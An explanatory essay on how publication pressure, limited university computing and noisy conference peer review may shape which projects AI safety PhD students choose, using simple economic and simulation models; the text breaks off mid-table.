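# Academic career incentives and the research agendas of PhD students in AI safety

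## How AI safety PhDs work and what would count as distortion

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue what their developers or users intend), the evaluation of dangerous abilities, interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model) and robustness. Many people enter the field through a PhD in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI. Doctoral students need publications and a professor's approval, and some hope to become professors themselves. People in the field disagree about whether these pressures pull students away from the safety problems that matter most. Some advise newcomers to avoid the PhD for that reason, while others think it gives a beginner more freedom than any other research job.

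### The course of a doctorate

A PhD takes three to seven years, depending largely on the country. *PhD Duration*, Bagdassarian's guide for applicants, gives three to four years for full-time study in the United Kingdom. PhDportal's *How Long Does a PhD Take?* gives five to seven for the United States; British students often finish sooner because they start research right away. People who received an American computer science doctorate in 2024 had spent a median of 5.7 years in the doctoral programme, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. A typical 2024 graduate therefore started around 2018, the year OpenAI built its first GPT language model.

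Few students pay for the degree themselves. About 87% of those 2024 graduates had received tuition waivers. Living costs are usually covered by a fellowship, teaching, or a research assistantship on a professor's grant, and the grant may fix the student's topic in advance.

The supervisor (advisor in American usage) is the professor who directs the student's work. Students may have little contact with them. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a former student in a German programme, describes perhaps one meeting a week, sometimes with a supervisor who is not an expert in the student's area. The writer says a PhD offers more freedom than a job with a manager, but that a student will rarely pursue an idea the supervisor hates. This is one person's experience, and the writer is less confident that it holds outside Germany.

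To graduate, a student must complete a dissertation or an equivalent project, a requirement included in the definition of a research doctorate in NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. In machine learning, the dissertation often consists largely of papers the student has already written, and those papers matter more than the dissertation for the student's later career. Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) write in *Choose Your Weapon*, a guide for academics without a company's budget, that each student needs an individual project leading to several first-author papers "so they can get a job afterwards".

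Individual projects are short. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors of papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other researchers adapt, and found a median project length of 123 days. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that a publishable result in biology can take an entire six-year PhD. A machine learning student chooses a new project many times during the degree, and career rewards can influence each choice, although a single bad one wastes months rather than the whole PhD.

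Most graduates in computing do not become academics. NCSES reports that among 2024 American graduates with a definite job in the country, excluding postdocs (temporary research posts), 28% were going to academic employers, down from 53% in 2004. Roughly half were going to industry.

### Where AI safety research has been done

Modern alignment research began outside universities. Transformer traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. A few academics then brought it to a wider audience. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that pursues making paperclips above all else. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the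 University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

From the early 2010s, DeepMind, and later OpenAI, gave people interested in safety more resources and research time than a university could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalls that it had room for research with no commercial use, and suspects that staff now find it harder to stay insulated from commercial pressure. From about 2022, as the companies turned their models into products, they tightened control over what employees could publish. Researchers who wanted neither a company's restrictions nor a university's pace went to nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which rely mostly on private donors.

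Student demand came late but then grew quickly. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a non-degree programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew roughly twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says in the same article that computer science departments have no shortage of students who want to work on safety. Some people move from programmes like MATS to PhDs. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a 2024 essay written partly for people leaving such programmes, recommends a PhD over working alone and warns that admissions run once a year, so anyone who missed that autumn's round could not start before September 2026.

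A student who starts a PhD with a safety agenda has often picked it up outside the university, from people who never needed a thesis committee to approve it. The dispute about academic incentives is largely about whether and how that agenda changes over the next five years.

### What distortion means

Distortion, in the sense used here, is the gap between the problems a student works on and those the same student, with the same skills and resources, would choose if only progress on safety counted. A small model makes the comparison exact. Let *F* be the set of projects that the student is able to carry out. For each project *p*, let *V*(*p*) be the progress on safety that the student expects from it, and *C*(*p*) the expected benefit to the student's career. Suppose the student picks the project with the highest value of

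*V*(*p*) + *w* × *C*(*p*),

where *w* is the weight that the student puts on career. With *w* at zero, the student would pick some project *p*₀. If a positive *w* leads to a different project *p*₁, the student's choice is distorted, and the loss is *V*(*p*₀) − *V*(*p*₁). A very ambitious student suffers no distortion at all if the project that helps safety most also happens to pay best.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes a typical allegation of distortion, that academics who hear a project idea often ask whether it would make a publishable and popular paper before they ask what it would do for safety. In the model's terms, they consider *C* before *V*.

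A constraint, by contrast, removes projects from *F*. In the discussion beneath that essay, one researcher recalls regularly dropping ideas for experiments because the necessary computing power seemed out of reach. A student with no career ambitions in the same laboratory would have dropped them too. More equipment would relieve the constraint, and a nonprofit with the same equipment would face the same limit. Over several years, constraints and incentives become harder to separate, since a student who picks a topic that funders like may end up with more computing power.

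Selection effects arise when someone compares two groups of researchers who were different to begin with. The same essay observes that respectable PhD programmes are often easier to get into than AI safety organisations, and suggests a PhD to people whom those organisations have turned down. If nonprofit staff later produced more useful work than PhD students, part of the difference would come from the nonprofits' hiring, and would remain even if universities rewarded exactly the right things. Selection can also favour universities, if people drawn to slow, fundamental questions prefer to work there.

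People also disagree about *V*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided". If a PhD student works on interpretability and publishes well, an observer who shares Hendrycks's opinion will think the student's talent is being wasted and may blame academic rewards. Another observer, who thinks interpretability is vital, will think the student is doing the right work and getting credit for it. The two could still disagree even if they knew everything about the student's motives.

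For this reason, an outsider's judgment that a student's agenda is "distorted" is contested. The outsider relies on their own estimate of *V* rather than the student's, and researchers have no agreed measure of progress on safety that could settle which estimate is better. Hendrycks's complaint, as Transformer reports it, also includes a causal claim, that the surge is due to the opinions of Anthropic's leadership and of grantmakers close to it. People who reject his judgment of the research can still test that claim against evidence.

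The same separation is possible for PhD students if researchers can observe whether topics change when the reward changes but the students and their resources stay the same. If a funder opens a new programme and students already in the field switch towards it with the same equipment, the money changed their topics, whether or not the new topics are better. Researchers can also ask students to rank their possible projects by value for safety, then compare the ranking with the projects they work on. This comparison uses each student's own judgement as the standard, so nobody needs to settle which safety problems matter.

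Surveys of this kind can miss distortion because people tend to come to believe in the work that pays them. *How to PhD*, an advice post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that academic incentives "will poison your brain" and tells students to decide what they want before this happens. If the post is right, a fourth-year student may sincerely rank a publishable project first, and the survey would record no distortion. Asking the same students at entry and again years later would help, although some of the change would come from learning, as when a reviewer or supervisor talks a student out of a bad idea.

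### What university computing allows

Because the definition holds resources fixed, applying it requires knowing what resources students have. According to Transformer, training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students, about their computing resources. Respondents typically had four GPUs for days at a time, and about 85% had no budget for renting computing power from cloud companies. One respondent reported sometimes waiting two to three days to use the university's machines, and another said that waits grew much longer around deadlines.

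The respondents to that April 2024 survey came through social media and word of mouth. Hao and colleagues found the same number in accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024, which used a median of four GPUs. However, only about one in six papers stated how many GPUs it used, and where the team could check a paper against its first author's own account, 46% of the authors reported more GPUs than the paper did. A few GPUs is still a reasonable estimate for an ordinary project.

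Four GPUs are enough to train some models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training on various chips and extrapolated to full runs. They estimated that, with careful optimisation, four A100s (data-centre GPUs made by Nvidia) would take 18 days to train a language model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model with 2.8 billion would take 71 days, and one with 6.9 billion would take 170, which is most of an academic year. Most respondents therefore used their GPUs to run existing models, to fine-tune them (train them a little further for a particular purpose) or to train small ones. Only 17% did any pre-training, the long first phase of training, and only on models below one billion parameters.

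PhD students can still do a good deal of safety research with little computing power. Commenters on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* give mechanistic interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, building benchmarks, and theory as examples. A student can also show that a new method works on a model of around seven billion parameters, but has little control over whether someone with a larger budget likes the result enough to try it at scale. Students can't run experiments that alter how a frontier model is trained.

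Despite the shortage of computing power, academic senior authors led 4,851 of the 6,517 foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected. At ICLR, the one conference in their sample that also releases rejected papers, accepted and rejected submissions had very similar distributions of GPU use. This gives little support to their conclusion that more computing power makes acceptance at top venues more likely. The effect on subject matter is clearer. Papers about pre-training used significantly more GPUs than the rest and made up only 13% of the total. Counts of finished papers also understate the constraint, because they omit projects that students abandoned for lack of hardware.

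Universities differ from one another in computing power almost as much as they differ from companies. Khandelwal and colleagues report that Swiss universities were soon to share 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while an American liberal arts college had four gaming-grade GPUs in one desktop computer. In India, Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch* describes one university with 24 A100s that rents time on them to researchers elsewhere. The projects a student can carry out may depend more on which university makes an offer than on the choice between a university and a nonprofit.

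Internships offer a way round the shortage of computing power. Academics who collaborate with companies such as Google or Meta can get time on internal clusters, but they cannot always publish or share the research, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Students who get computing power this way may therefore be unable to publish some of the papers they need.

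Public bodies and companies widened access to AI research resources in 2026. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that the NSF announced an operations centre for its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. *After the Award* (2026) lists more than a dozen broadly similar programmes, run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Stanford and the University of Toronto among others; three had closed to applicants before the survey captured their pages. The largest new offer came from OpenAI, which promised 100,000 scientists free use of its best public model through 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab*, the company selects faculty and postdocs, who may each invite up to four collaborators. A PhD student would presumably need an invitation. OpenAI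 also runs a separate programme that gives qualifying projects credits for automated queries to its models, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

None of OpenAI's offers gives students access to the internals of its models. Black-box access means being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), architecture and activations (the intermediate values it computes). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access to frontier models, at the developer's discretion. Its examples of deeper access involve the American and British government institutes for testing AI and two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, but no university groups.

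Developers restrict white-box access partly for security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that such access allows the most accurate evaluations but also helps an outsider reconstruct the model. Supervised interfaces or visits to the developer's premises would reduce the risk. Meanwhile, students do their white-box work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama family was the most used in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied. Some company employees told Transformer that they have little more access than academics do.

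Better equipment would not remove every obstacle to large projects. Togelius and Yannakakis point out that a big experiment occupies a whole team for months or years and yields a paper with one first author, while much of the labour is engineering that earns little academic credit. PhD students in a laboratory with ten thousand GPUs would still each need first-author papers, so the reward system, rather than the hardware, would determine which projects got done.

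### A strong claim and a weak claim

Critics of academic incentives tend to move between two claims. The strong claim is that good safety work cannot survive in a university, because people who attempt it eventually leave after losing funding, jobs and standing to people who choose work that advances their careers. The weak claim is that universities give out money and prestige by a process only loosely connected to the quality or importance of research, so some people do valuable work and many do not.

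The strong claim allows almost no exceptions, so counterexamples weaken it. Krueger works on alignment and holds a professorship. Russell is a weaker counterexample, because he was already an established academic when he founded his centre and could take the risk. But individual cases cannot show how often students keep both an ambitious safety agenda and an academic career. Measuring that would require following a whole cohort of students who began with such agendas and comparing them with equally able students who chose less risky topics. The cohort would have to include the people who left, who are the hardest to find.

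The weak claim allows for successful safety professors, so a list of them cannot refute it. Testing it requires measuring, across many projects, how closely acceptances, citations and job offers correlate with an independent judgement of a project's worth. Disagreement about *V* matters here too, because the result may depend on who judges. Even a weak correlation would not establish distortion unless students also respond to the rewards. A student might ignore them, or find that enough worthwhile projects are also publishable.

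Complaints about academia often support neither claim on their own. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says that most academic papers never affect the world, which may well be true, but most exploratory projects fail in any setting. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which defends the degree, argues more generally that many of the drawbacks people blame on the PhD come with any open-ended research. A low success rate counts against universities only if similar people doing similarly risky work elsewhere succeed more often.

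The two claims also lead to different advice. If the strong claim were true, people who care about safety should stay out of academia. Under the weak claim, they could enter but would need to look for projects that serve safety and can also be published. It can be hard to tell from a critic's harsh language which claim they hold. *How to PhD* calls academic incentives "nefarious and horrible", yet its position is the weak claim, since its author was doing a PhD at the time and advises readers on how to spend part of theirs on directly useful papers.

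## How the need to publish changes which project a student picks

A hiring committee can easily count a student's papers but can't measure how much safer they have made AI systems. Many jobs have this problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's model, the opponents can be right, and the model applies fairly well to PhD students.

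### Papers as the measured part of the job

In a simple version of the model, a worker splits effort between a task that the employer can measure, *t*₁, and one that the employer can't, *t*₂. The employer sees a noisy signal of the measured task, *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, and pays *αx* + *β*, where *β* is a fixed wage and *α* is a bonus per unit of measured output. Working costs the worker *K*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which depends on total effort and not on how the worker divides it. Leaving out a deduction for risk, the worker's expected payoff is

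*αt*₁ + *β* − *K*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

If the worker moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, the work is no harder and the pay rises by *α*. The same is true of every other hour, so any bonus above zero reduces *t*₂, the time spent on the unmeasured task, to zero. If the employer gets nothing of value when the worker neglects the unmeasured task, the best policy is to pay no bonus. People still work for a fixed wage in this model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that they enjoy working up to a point and will divide that time between the tasks as the employer asks.

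For a PhD student, *t*₁ is effort that helps get a paper accepted, such as adding the comparisons that reviewers expect. *t*₂ is effort that makes the work more useful for safety without making it easier to publish. The error *ε* includes luck in peer review, *β* is the stipend, and *α* is what one more paper adds to the student's prospects. The employer could be a donor who funds the PhD to make AI safer. A firm can abolish its own bonus, but the student's stipend is usually fixed already, and the bonus comes from whoever hires the student afterwards. Most of *α* would therefore remain even if a university stopped counting papers.

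Measured and unmeasured work don't always compete. For the general case, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus is proportional to

*G*₁ − *G*₂ × *K*₁₂ / *K*₂₂.

Here *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. *K*₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes further work on the other, and *K*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. *K*₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, and the bonus should then be smaller, possibly even negative. If one task makes the other easier, *K*₁₂ is negative and a bonus for papers also helps safety. For instance, writing a paper may force a student to run the control experiment that reveals whether a safety method works. The harm from counting papers therefore depends on how much publishable work takes effort away from useful work, which probably varies by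 topic.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A nonprofit could organise a team this way. PhD students can't specialise so easily, because each needs first-author papers.

### Selection when nobody responds to rewards

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker responds to a bonus. Publication pressure can also change research when no scientist responds to it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates a community in which nobody cheats or changes methods for gain. Laboratories that publish more produce more new laboratories, because their students are more likely to get research groups of their own, and those students keep most of the methods they learned.

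The simulated community has 100 laboratories. Each has a power *W*, the probability that it detects a true effect, and an effort *e* between 1 and 100, the care that it takes to avoid false findings. In each round, a laboratory starts a study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*,

so careful laboratories start fewer. One in ten new hypotheses is true. A laboratory confirms a true hypothesis with probability *W* and wrongly confirms a false one with probability

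*f* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

In the simulation, laboratories always publish positive results on new hypotheses and never publish negative ones. At the end of the round, the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again and copies the one with the most accumulated credit. The copy inherits its parent's traits, but a trait has a 1% chance of shifting slightly at random.

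Smaldino and McElreath averaged 50 runs of a million rounds each. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 1, so laboratories confirmed every hypothesis they tested. Researchers in a real field would not tolerate that, so they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve from a starting value of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Effort then fell sharply, and false findings multiplied.

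The pressure is so strong because, according to the equations, a laboratory that puts in less effort publishes far more papers. With effort at 75, a laboratory publishes about 0.08 papers a round, of which 36% are false. With effort at the minimum of 1, it publishes 0.68, of which 88% are false. The low-effort laboratory also publishes more true findings (0.08 a round against 0.05) because it works faster, but a reader has to pick them out from a much larger number of false ones.

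Smaldino and McElreath then tried to save the careful laboratories through replication, which means repeating published studies. They assumed that journals would accept every replication and that a laboratory would lose 100 times the credit for a new finding if another group failed to reproduce it. Even when half of all studies were replications, the laboratories' effort eventually fell to its minimum. Punishment could make careful laboratories better off on average, but some careless ones escaped it by luck and ended up with the most credit, so the program kept copying them.

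Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt Smaldino and McElreath's simulation from its written description and got the same central result. They also found a coding error in the original that had stopped a laboratory's inclination to replicate from affecting its behaviour. With the error fixed, replications rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 rounds, because sloppy replications were quick to do and certain to be published. Replications then declined once sloppy new research brought greater rewards. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction, and their conclusions stand.

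The simulation covers research methods, not the choice between important and trivial topics. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that the choice of topics would suffer too, because researchers who need years for a hard problem may end up without jobs. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) applies the same framework to risky and conservative projects. It finds that selection for success can favour risky science, but disfavours it if success in risky work is harder to pass on to students. This could happen because supervisors can teach students their methods, but some of their success came from luck.

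If selection works this way, a field's agenda can drift even when its students choose problems they sincerely think are good. They learn what counts as a good problem from successful supervisors.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) write in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* that such a drift needs only bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, and a link between getting through them and metrics that people can exploit. Academic AI research plausibly has both. But AI safety in universities is young. A student who joined Russell's centre when it opened in 2016 and took the median time would have finished around 2022, and few of that cohort can have since supervised a PhD student through to graduation. Unlike direct responses to rewards, selection takes academic generations, so it probably explains little of what safety students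 work on now, unless they inherited habits that machine learning as a whole had acquired earlier.

### Two projects compared

An invented example shows how much the need to publish could directly change a student's choice between two types of project. Project A might test a known attack on a newly released model. Project B might look for a way to detect whether a model is concealing what it knows. The student estimates each project's safety value in arbitrary units, and this value doesn't depend on whether a journal or conference accepts the paper.

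| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months | 18 months |
| Chance of a paper | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Safety value | 1 | 6 |
| Papers per year | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Safety value per year | 2 | 4 |

If the student puts weight *w* on papers and 1 − *w* on safety value, a year of A scores 1.2*w* + 2(1 − *w*) and a year of B scores 0.13*w* + 4(1 − *w*). The student picks B when *w* is below about 0.65, and above that picks A and gives up half of the safety value. At that threshold, one paper is worth about 1.9 units of safety value to the student, nearly twice what one project A contributes.

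A student with *w* at 0.6 therefore picks the same project as one who cares only about safety, while a student at 0.7 picks the same project as one who cares only about their career. With more projects to choose from, the change would be more gradual, but a moderate interest in one's career still need not affect the choice.

In the example, B's slowness is a bigger obstacle than its risk of rejection. If reviewers accepted B as often as A, B would still take three times as long, so it would yield 0.4 papers a year and the switching point would rise only from 0.65 to 0.71. More open-minded reviewers would therefore help less than dividing B into stages that each produce a paper.

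### A degree with a threshold, a job with a contest

Giving every paper the same weight is a simplification, because the value of the next paper depends on how many the student already has and what the papers are for. Suppose the PhD lasts five years and the department expects about three papers. The table compares four ways to spend the time. Its averages include unfinished projects in proportion to the time spent on them, while the chance of reaching three papers is based only on finished projects.

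| Plan for five years | Average papers | Safety value | Chance of at least three papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 6 | 10 | 99% |
| Three years of A, two of B | 3.9 | 14 | 85% |
| A until the third paper, then B | 3.3 | about 15 | 99% |
| Only B | 0.7 | 20 | under 1% |

Working only on B is best for safety, but the student would almost certainly not get the degree. Spending three years on A and two on B raises the safety value from 10 to 14 compared with A alone, with a 15% risk of having too few papers. The student can do better by waiting to see how the early papers fare before switching to B. Getting three papers from A takes two and a half years on average, which leaves two and a half years for B. The order of the projects therefore matters a great deal when the degree requires a set number of papers, and a fourth-year student who already has three is freer than almost anyone else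 in the system. Students may not use that freedom, though, because after several years of short projects they may have lost interest in long ones.

When students compete for a job, no fixed number of papers is enough. Suppose two equally able students want the same job, which goes to whoever has more papers. If both spend three years on A and two on B, each has an even chance. If one instead spends all five years on A, that student averages six papers and wins more than four times in five, so the other has to do the same to keep up. Their chances are then even again, but the combined safety value of their work has fallen from 28 to 20. If only one of them went back to spending two years on B, that student would probably lose the job.

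PhD students mostly need to meet a threshold to graduate, but they have to compete with other candidates to become professors. A student who plans to leave academia after graduating may therefore face much weaker pressure to publish than one who wants a professorship. For students who want to become professors, the best choice of project also depends on what hiring committees count. If committees compared each candidate's best paper rather than the number of papers, a student might do well to gamble on B.

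### Evidence from medicine and chemistry

In the example, the project that is better for safety is also harder to publish. It is hard to test whether reviewers mark down ambitious work, because low marks may just reflect bad ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers evaluated 15 randomly assigned proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reading it.

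A librarian assigned subject keywords to each proposal, and the team ranked the proposals by novelty, measured as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. Going from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a score 2.67 points lower (standard error 0.64), after adjusting for the evaluator, the topic, the applicant's publications and the proposal's format. The estimate uses the 689 scores for applicants from the host university, for whom the team had the necessary background data. The negative association came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty was associated with a higher score.

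Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so their evidence about novelty is weaker than a randomised experiment would normally provide. The random assignment does establish that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, by about one point across the full range. The team could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average, in which case their low scores were fair. Either way, applicants have reason to propose work that is somewhat original but not highly so.

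Scientists' published work fits that lesson. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a preprint of an article published in 2015, analysed about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedicine and chemistry. They built a network that linked two chemicals if they appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated known ones, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the network. These proportions barely changed, although the number of possible new links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. The pattern is less extreme when counted by paper. *Pressure to 'publish or perish' may discourage innovative research, study suggests* (2015), a press release from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that over 60% of papers contained no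 new connection.

Among published papers, riskier ones attracted more citations. Foster and colleagues found averages of 8.38 citations for papers that only repeated known links, 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. By their calculation, a scientist who wants only citations should try for a new link if its chance of publication is at least 76% of a conventional project's (8.38 / 11.00), and for a new chemical if it is at least 65%. If the conventional project succeeds six times in ten, like project A, the risky ones need success rates of about 46% and 39%, so project B, at 20%, would not be worth trying.

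Foster and colleagues think innovative projects are unlikely to succeed often enough to justify the risk, and conclude that innovation is a poor choice for scientists who want steady rewards. But failed projects leave no abstracts, so nobody knows the actual success rates. The calculation also ignores time, so it probably overstates the rewards of risky projects if they take longer. Some scientists still take more risks than citations alone would justify. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had more novel links in their work than other authors did, which Foster and colleagues take as a sign that researchers sometimes take risks for fame. However, a sample of winners excludes scientists who took such risks and failed.

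It is also uncertain how much of this applies to PhD students. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a young researcher who chooses incremental experiments under pressure to publish. But the 2013 analysis pools authors of all ages, so it can't show that young researchers are more cautious. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers found that funders must pay a high price to get scientists to change direction. A first-year student has less expertise to abandon than an established scientist and may respond to smaller rewards, though that is a guess.

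Novelty is an imperfect measure of value. An AI safety student who checks whether an existing safeguard still works on a new model would count as a traditionalist in Foster and colleagues' scheme, but the result may matter a great deal. A bias against novelty therefore distorts safety students' choices only to the extent that the work they consider most valuable is novel.

### Motivation and honest feedback

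Smaldino and McElreath write that many scientists, if not most, are truly driven to discover the truth, and people who enter AI safety because they fear a catastrophe may be especially committed. In the two-project example, such students have a low *w* and choose B whenever they are free to. Commitment gives less protection against a threshold, because even a student who cares nothing for career needs the degree to continue in research and so will do enough of A to get it. Commitment also doesn't protect against selection, since a committed student who publishes little may have to leave.

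The example also treats B's safety value of 6 as known, but in practice it is a forecast by a student who may have little experience and a strong attachment to the idea. If the true value is 3, B contributes 2 units a year, the same as A, and pressure to publish does not reduce the student's contribution to safety. Ambitious beginners could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Regular publication would help them discover the error, because a student who works on A for five years gets reviewers' judgments ten times, compared with three times for a student who works on B. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, publishing, the measured task, would then make the unmeasured task easier.

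Acceptances and rejections help a student choose projects only if they are informative. Reviewers can often tell whether an experiment supports a claim, but they have less to go on when they judge whether the claim matters for safety. How carefully they review also depends on their workload. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a community in which authors choose between exploratory work and work aimed at acceptance, while reviewers choose between checking carefully and looking quickly at surface signs of quality. Under some conditions, the community can settle into either of two stable states. When most reviewers are careful, exploratory papers are accepted often enough that authors keep writing them. When most reviewers look quickly, work aimed at acceptance is more successful, and the extra submissions make careful reviewing more of a burden. The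 model uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't show which state a real conference is in. The difference matters to a student who relies on acceptances as feedback, because acceptances from quick reviewers mainly reflect what those reviewers like.

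## What machine learning conferences reward, and which safety work that favours

In machine learning, the most valued papers are those accepted at three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which play the role of leading journals in other sciences. Each conference announces nearly all of its decisions together. Each also has only one main deadline a year, so a student who misses it by a day may wait months for the next one.

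### From deadline to decision

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) gives 6 May as the submission deadline and 24 September as the date for decisions. That 141-day wait is longer than the 123 days that Hao and colleagues found for a typical foundation-model project. Reviewers had four weeks for their reviews. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had five days to draft a reply, followed by a week of discussion. These dates come from NeurIPS's (2026) guidelines for its evaluations and datasets track, which keeps the main track's timetable.

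Under the NeurIPS 2026 main-track handbook, reviewers mark each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). A paper with well-known results is the handbook's example of a strong reject. An area chair, a more senior volunteer who handles a batch of papers, tells the authors which objections matter most. The authors can add new results in their reply (the rebuttal) but can't upload a revised paper. A student with four GPUs may be unable to run a large experiment that a reviewer requests in July, although the handbook includes a reminder to reviewers that authors may lack computing power.

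Reviewers' scores alone don't decide which papers NeurIPS accepts. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs describe accepting papers that reviewers disliked, because an area chair fought for them. They also rejected some high-scoring papers after an area chair found flaws that the reviewers had missed.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
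|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

The ICLR figures come from a fact sheet by ICLR (2026) and a retrospective by ICLR (2026), and the ICML 2026 figures come from a fact sheet by ICML (2026). The ICML 2025 count comes from an organisers' email that a user quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025). That count excludes papers rejected without review, but submissions to ICML still roughly doubled in a year.

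Acceptance rates that count withdrawn papers understate the chances of a paper that stays in until the decision. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers from ICLR 2026, and 39% of the papers that received a decision were accepted. Many authors presumably withdrew after seeing poor reviews, so a student with similar reviews can't expect a 39% chance by staying in.

A rejected paper usually goes to another conference. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) gives the next ICML deadline as 22 January, so a paper that NeurIPS rejects in September can be under review again within four months. If ICML accepts it, about a year will have passed since the student first submitted it.

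### How much depends on the reviewers

NeurIPS has tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, and again on a larger scale in 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. One committee accepted and the other rejected about 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

Two committees that reject most papers will agree about many of them by chance, so even those low rates of disagreement can mean that they accept quite different papers. If each accepted a random quarter of submissions, they would disagree on 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). When they disagree on 23%, each committee accepts 11.5% of all submissions that the other would reject, which is 46% of the quarter it accepts.

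The NeurIPS chairs think that growth since then has made review noisier. Submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the chairs had to recruit more first-time area chairs. They add that experienced reviewers can struggle with new topics that don't yet have an established group of experts, which describes much of AI safety. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or criticising the paper in private.

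At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and published the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and collusion, the organisers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would have ended. According to ICLR, decisions still followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. But some students will have lost the benefit of a good rebuttal.

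Noise in peer review gives students a reason to write many small papers. Suppose a year's work could become one substantial paper with a chance *b* of acceptance, or three small ones, each with a chance *s*. Splitting the work produces more accepted papers on average whenever 3*s* is greater than *b*.

| Quality of review | Substantial paper (*b*) | Each small paper (*s*) | Average papers if the student splits the work |
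|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with a high standard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
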